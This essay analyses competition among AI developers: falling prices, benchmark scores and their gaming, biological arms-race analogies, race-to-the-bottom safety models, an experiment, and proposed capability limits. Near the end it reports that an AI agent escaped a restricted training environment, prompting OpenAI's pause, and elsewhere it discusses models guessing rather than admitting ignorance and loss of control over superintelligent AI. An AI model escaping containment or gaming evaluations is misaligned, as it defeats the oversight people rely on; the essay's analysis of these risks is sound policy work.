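The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks them on an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, performs as well as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's top model from September, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Willison describes a chart on which the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about 2.8 cents per task, while models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much.

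The newest models can still become more expensive. According to LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model launched with an 83 percent price increase, although independent testers saw no major advance. Customers who buy at that price seem to be paying for rank, but those willing to wait until November could have the same ability for much less.

Competition can also restrain spending. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two AI developers that choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Competition can reduce what each earns from additional capability, so both have less reason to expand.

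Many people use the models that competing AI companies develop. Graylin reports more than 100 million daily users for ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, have had over 700 million downloads and led to more than 180,000 derivative models. Downloads are a poor measure of benefit, but the derivatives are direct evidence that outsiders reuse what a competitor paid to develop.

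Some users, though, gain from AI only by getting ahead of their rivals. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models investment firms that use AI to find patterns in markets. Once enough firms have adopted it, AI brings them no net gain, but a firm that gives it up falls behind, so they all keep paying for upgrades. An AI company's revenue from such customers comes from a second antler race, so what users pay is an unreliable guide to what society gains.

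Scientific results are less vulnerable to this objection, because a theorem stays proved whichever company is ahead. OpenAI published two results on the gaps between prime numbers when it released GPT-6 Astra. It also said the model had found two previously unknown ways around a security barrier in the Chrome browser, which OpenAI was reporting to the developers. Once they fix the flaws, everyone who uses Chrome benefits. Lucking and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Zvi Griliches that knowledge loses value to its owner as others copy it, but keeps most or all of its value to society.

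### Whether the last dollar was well spent

Defenders of the waste view can accept all this and reply that useful output doesn't show that the last dollar was well spent. Suppose an industry spends $700 billion and creates $1,400 billion of benefit, an average of $2 for each dollar spent. If the final $200 billion added only $50 billion of that benefit, the industry still wasted $150 billion.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that extra computing power improves models less and less, so developers with small budgets will approach the performance of the leaders. Even a company that expands its computing exponentially faster than others would eventually have little advantage. If so, the last dollar a company spends does little to improve its models or secure a lasting lead. But their analysis concerns systems that learn to predict the next word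 in a fixed kind of text, and companies now train models in other ways too.

The money and electricity that go into AI could be used for other things. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that investment in AI should be judged by comparing its full social return with that of realistic alternatives. It cites Ireland, where data centres accounted for 22 percent of electricity demand in 2024 and could reach 31 percent by 2034.

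The telecom boom is a more hopeful precedent because users kept the cheap fibre-optic cable. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) makes a similar point about the internet, which became central to the economy even though many internet companies of that time were worth far less than investors paid for them.

Chips are a less useful legacy of overbuilding than fibre-optic cable, because cable is more likely to still work when demand arrives late. Suppose fibre lasts twenty years and a chip lasts four. If demand arrives five years late, the fibre still has three-quarters of its life left and the chip is worthless. The delay would be costly even on Amazon's longer estimate of a chip's life. Buildings and power lines last longer than chips, and discoveries made with the chips may last longest. If AI companies overbuilt, they would therefore leave society mainly with knowledge, and only to the extent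 that they shared it.

### What scores tell buyers

Displays can also help buyers, who can't fully judge a model before they use it, and researchers choosing an employer, who can't see inside a lab. In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), a talk from June, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis said that its tests help millions of people choose between AI products, and that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had recently cited them when announcing models.

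A score works as a costly signal only if weak labs can't easily fake it. If a high score is worth B to a lab, and costs a strong lab C₁ and a weak lab C₂, only the strong lab will pursue it when C₁ < B < C₂. Cheating lowers C₂ until buyers can no longer use the score to distinguish strong labs from weak ones. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) describes this in machine-learning contests that award prizes for results on a fixed set of data. Contestants adjust their settings and resubmit until they get a high score, without solving the underlying problem, and organizers can't easily detect this among thousands of entries.

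Private test questions make high scores harder to fake. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, has both public and private questions. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If labs had trained their models on the public questions, the public scores should have been higher, so there is little sign of that kind of cheating.

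An honest score can still leave out a lot. The same test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one, instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In autumn 2026 this guessing rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its overall index, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon.

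The ranking of the models depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, and its net score of 46, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies that it got about 22 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its guessing rate imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Claude ranks higher if only correct answers count, but Gemini ranks higher if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good, as it might for a doctor or a lawyer.

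A test with no penalty for mistakes also encourages guessing. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and a blank answer scores zero, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. If the test deducts one point for a mistake, a guess scores 2p − 1 on average, which is better than a blank only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

Progress on this measure can stall while a model's overall rank rises, as happened with OpenAI's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored five points higher on the overall index but had a guessing rate of 59 percent. Part of that increase may come from changes to the questions in October. Sebastian Raschka, who tracks these scores, cautions that results from different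 versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

Buyers learn from experience. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra from users, who find it very intelligent but bad at working out what they want. This is a commentator's impression, not a survey, but it suggests that a high score won't protect a model for long if customers dislike using it.

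### Emlen's three conditions

Biology also offers a way to predict when arms races occur. Douglas Emlen, a University of Montana biologist who worked on the Yellowstone study of elk and wolves, argues in his book *Animal Weapons* that extravagant weapons require intense competition, a resource that one animal can defend, and one-on-one fights. *Extravagant Results of Nature's Arms Race* (Wade, 2009) describes the dung beetles that led Emlen to study the question. Males of tunnelling species guard their tunnels against other males and have horns. Males of species that roll balls of dung away also fight constantly but have no horns. The beetle with the bigger horn usually wins in a tunnel, where it faces one challenger at a time, whereas rivals in the open can come from any side.

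AI companies clearly meet the condition of intense competition. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis already lists it as deprecated.

It is less clear that AI companies are competing for something they can defend. Graylin estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, and that Chinese models sell for about a tenth of the price. On Cursor, a programming tool, the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025. Cursor's own Composer 2 turned out to be a modified version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. A company can hardly keep a lead when others can download its model and build on it. It may find it easier to keep customers, especially those who already depend on its cloud or office software. Fast imitation weakens the antler comparison but strengthens the case for real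 gains, because it spreads knowledge and lowers prices.

The condition of one-on-one contests fits AI competition worst. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese labs all compete at once, and buyers can choose different models for different jobs. In Artificial Analysis's November results, Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall index, GPT-6.2 Astra led in building 3D scenes, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offered the best combinations of ability and cost.

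Whether more labs mean more waste depends on how strongly spending affects who wins, as well as on how many compete. In the simple contest for a prize, total spending rises with the number of rivals. That model assumes that spending buys as much advantage in a crowd as in a duel, but Emlen argues that it does not. Suppose that in a crowd the odds depend on the square root of each rival's spending. Five rivals competing for a prize of 100 would then spend 8 each, or 40 in total, compared with 50 for two rivals in the simple contest.

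The United States and China look more like two beetles in a tunnel. Graylin disputes this too, arguing that Washington is pursuing superintelligence while China concentrates on spreading cheap, practical AI through its economy and abroad. If that is right, the two countries are not fighting over the same thing. But a government has reason to race if it believes, even mistakenly, that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a permanent advantage.

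## The case that the main harm is danger, and what agreed limits could do

Critics who think danger is the main harm of AI competition worry mostly about companies shortening their safety tests to release models sooner, which may harm people who have no part in the race. They are less concerned about companies wasting investors' money on data centres they don't need, and they use different models from Frank's.

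### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

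Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when s·e/µ = 1/n, which gives:

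s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is greater than 1, teams take full precautions. When µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

The two teams are in the same trap as Frank's elk. Each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.5. But a team that took full precautions alone would win only one time in eight, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125. Unlike an antler race, in which each bull bears the burden of his own antlers, an AI race can cause a disaster that harms people who took no part in it.

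Information increases the danger. If each team knows its own capability, or every team's, the chance of disaster for the same two teams rises from 50 to 67 percent. For example, a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut its precautions. Extra teams usually add to the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, their formula gives a 3 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

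*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies might enter a race to the bottom. One company tests less so that it can release sooner, and its rivals do the same to keep up. They all end up in roughly the same relative positions, with less safety than they wanted.

### Military rivals and wooden horses

In a military arms race, a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels threatened and arms in turn, and both may end up less secure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this reasoning to the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that a country that races could be overtaken, trigger a war, or lose control of AI far more intelligent than people. War becomes more likely partly because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides may expect to win. States may also be quick to strike in a crisis if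 they fear that a rival's AI could find their submarines. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks, but even false fears can start wars. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so US efforts to win a race could provoke China into one.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that going fast doesn't necessarily benefit even the racer. Grace imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each trying to do so before its enemies, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. The fact that the cities are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Grace argues that this matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great burdens on others and to dismiss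 attempts at coordination.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, Grace's conclusion holds only under some conditions. Two teams that don't know their capabilities take full precautions if µ is 1 and e, which measures how much each team minds the other's success, is at most 0.5. With more enmity, each team benefits from cutting safety. The image of the horse also leaves out the possibility that agents hidden in a neighbour's horse might attack other cities, so a city that refuses its own horse may still need its neighbours to refuse theirs.

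| Model | What rivals compete for | Who bears the harm | What an equal cut would do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antler race | Rank in a contest | The rivals, each paying for its own effort | Save resources without changing who wins | A tax or mutual limit on spending |
| Race to the bottom | Finishing first | Anyone a disaster reaches | Lower the risk with little change in rank, if all cut corners less | Shared safety standards |
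| Military arms race | Security against each other | Both states, and others if war breaks out | Save money and reduce fear, if each side can check the other | Verified arms control |
| Trojan horse race | A prize that may be a trap | The racer, and perhaps everyone else | Help all racers, though one might gain by stopping alone | Finding out what is inside before going further |

A race can be wasteful, dangerous or both. A company that chases a lucky leaderboard score wastes effort but puts nobody at risk. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* create danger without waste, because they go faster only by leaving out precautions, which requires no extra spending, and if they are lucky the result is worth having. Two labs that each spend billions to reach the same hazardous capability a month earlier, and skip tests to do it, produce both harms. Reducing the waste would not necessarily reduce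 the danger, because a lab with a smaller budget might cut safety work first.

### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them up and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. In each round, Unsafe also earned a player 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

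A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These rules strongly reward a player for matching an unsafe rival. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player who always chose Unsafe could expect about 109 units when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 49 when it was 60 percent and 12 when it was 90 percent. So at the two higher levels, a player with a careful rival would do better by choosing Safe too. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would earn only 5.4 units and never win the prize.

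Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They also registered a prediction that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices, and this failed too. They added the 10 percent group later.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players copied each other. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

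The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about 34 percent higher odds of an Unsafe choice in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and 27 percent in another (p = 0.11). But the estimates suggest that players who had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were further ahead. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and caution against reading them as cause and effect. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The result about copying is a reasonable hypothesis about AI companies, but the experiment did not measure their behavior.

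### Hidden progress

Players in the experiment saw each other's moves after every round, but AI companies often don't, because a lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study how this secrecy affects restraint.

Two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Meanwhile safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Firm 1 earns:

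e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities, α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β, which is smaller, measures how much it loses from its rival's. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g and their profits by (1 − g)(α − β). Whether they can restrain themselves depends on how this compares with λ, the risk of disaster per unit of time while they race:

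- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain permanent restraint.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable. Firms prefer restraint, but one that slows down alone may simply lose its lead.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing is no longer stable. Even against a rival that never slows down, the leader gains from at least a brief slowdown, because the leader's capability determines the risk.

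When the risk is high, then, Grace is right that racing can be a mistake even for a selfish leader.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag L. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of L(1 − g) before the other can respond. Restraint fails at low risk whatever the lag, can survive any lag at high risk, and in between survives only if the lag is short enough. Their formulas for a constant risk give the longest tolerable lag. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, it is about 0.09 (arbitrary) units of time when λ is 0.6 and about 0.61 when λ is 0.9. Restraint can therefore survive much more secrecy when the risk is higher.

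Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend revealing internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but in their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to what others do, so information about a close rival only adds pressure. Firms that interact repeatedly can use the same information to catch cheating and threaten to race in return.

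The model has only two firms, and both know exactly how far safety research has got and how quickly the risk rises. Real companies disagree about these things, and a company that thinks the risk is low has no selfish reason to slow down.

### Taxes and limits

Frank would rather tax positional spending than ban it. His progressive consumption tax would apply to what a household earns minus what it saves, at rates that rise with spending. People who value something highly could still buy it, while others would cut back. In the simple contest for a prize of 100, a 100% tax on spending would cut what each of two rivals spends from 25 to 12.5. Each would still pay 25 in total, but half would go to the public.

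Frank also argues that rivals can gain from limits that bind them all. One of his favourite examples, from the economist Thomas Schelling, is that hockey players go without helmets when free to choose but vote for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. The hockey example is closer to the AI race than the elk example is, because the players give up safety for a small advantage.

A tax works better against waste than against danger. If a government sets the rate slightly too low, rivals waste a little more money than they should. But the same mistake could also let a company build an AI system that nobody can control, and the tax revenue would not undo the harm. A limit on what companies may build is therefore easier to defend when the harm could be sudden and irreversible, provided someone can measure what the limit restricts.

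In 2026 leaders of AI companies began asking for such limits. In June Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed "pacing the frontier" in September, in which companies would slow down so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

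On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control, and also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

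Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a yardstick a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, publishing the figures shortens the lag.

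Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate, but he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Labs measure loss after a model has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model learns to solve problems and write code. Loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Elk would have the same problem if they agreed to limit the length of their antlers and then grew them thicker.

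In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved over time 52 percent as fast as the best models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading labs, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because labs that could no longer lower perplexity would work harder on other ways to improve their models. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies to the leading labs' closed models, especially after a limit had changed how those labs work.

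### Cheats, outsiders and incumbents

As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Frank's hockey rule works because a referee can see whether a player is wearing a helmet. But a lab measures perplexity on its own computers, so an inspector would have to know which models the lab has trained and what text it tested them on. Evaluators inside the labs could check this, but only at labs that let them in.

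Companies outside an agreement could undermine it, and Graylin estimates that the best Chinese models are close behind the American ones. But a limit on capability, unlike a limit on speed, doesn't fail as soon as an outsider catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint, the leader waits at the edge of what is safe, the follower races until it draws level, and then both move forward with safety research. The danger comes if the follower keeps going. A leader that expects this has less reason to wait. An agreement among American companies might therefore work for a while, but it would eventually need China's participation or another way to restrain Chinese labs.

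Critics also suspect that limits would serve the companies asking for them. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Kuhle's antler model gives this suspicion some support. In it, all firms earn more when they all cut their investment, which is also why companies form cartels. Customers would have to wait longer for better AI models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge when there are too many, which would reduce competition even more directly.

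How much limits protect incumbents depends on their design. A ceiling that applies to everyone restricts the leaders first and gives smaller companies time to catch up, so the leaders could lose their advantage. Expensive audits would favor large companies if every company had to pay for them, since large companies can afford them more easily. A ceiling set below the best models already on sale would also protect incumbents if it exempted those models, because no newcomer could legally match them.
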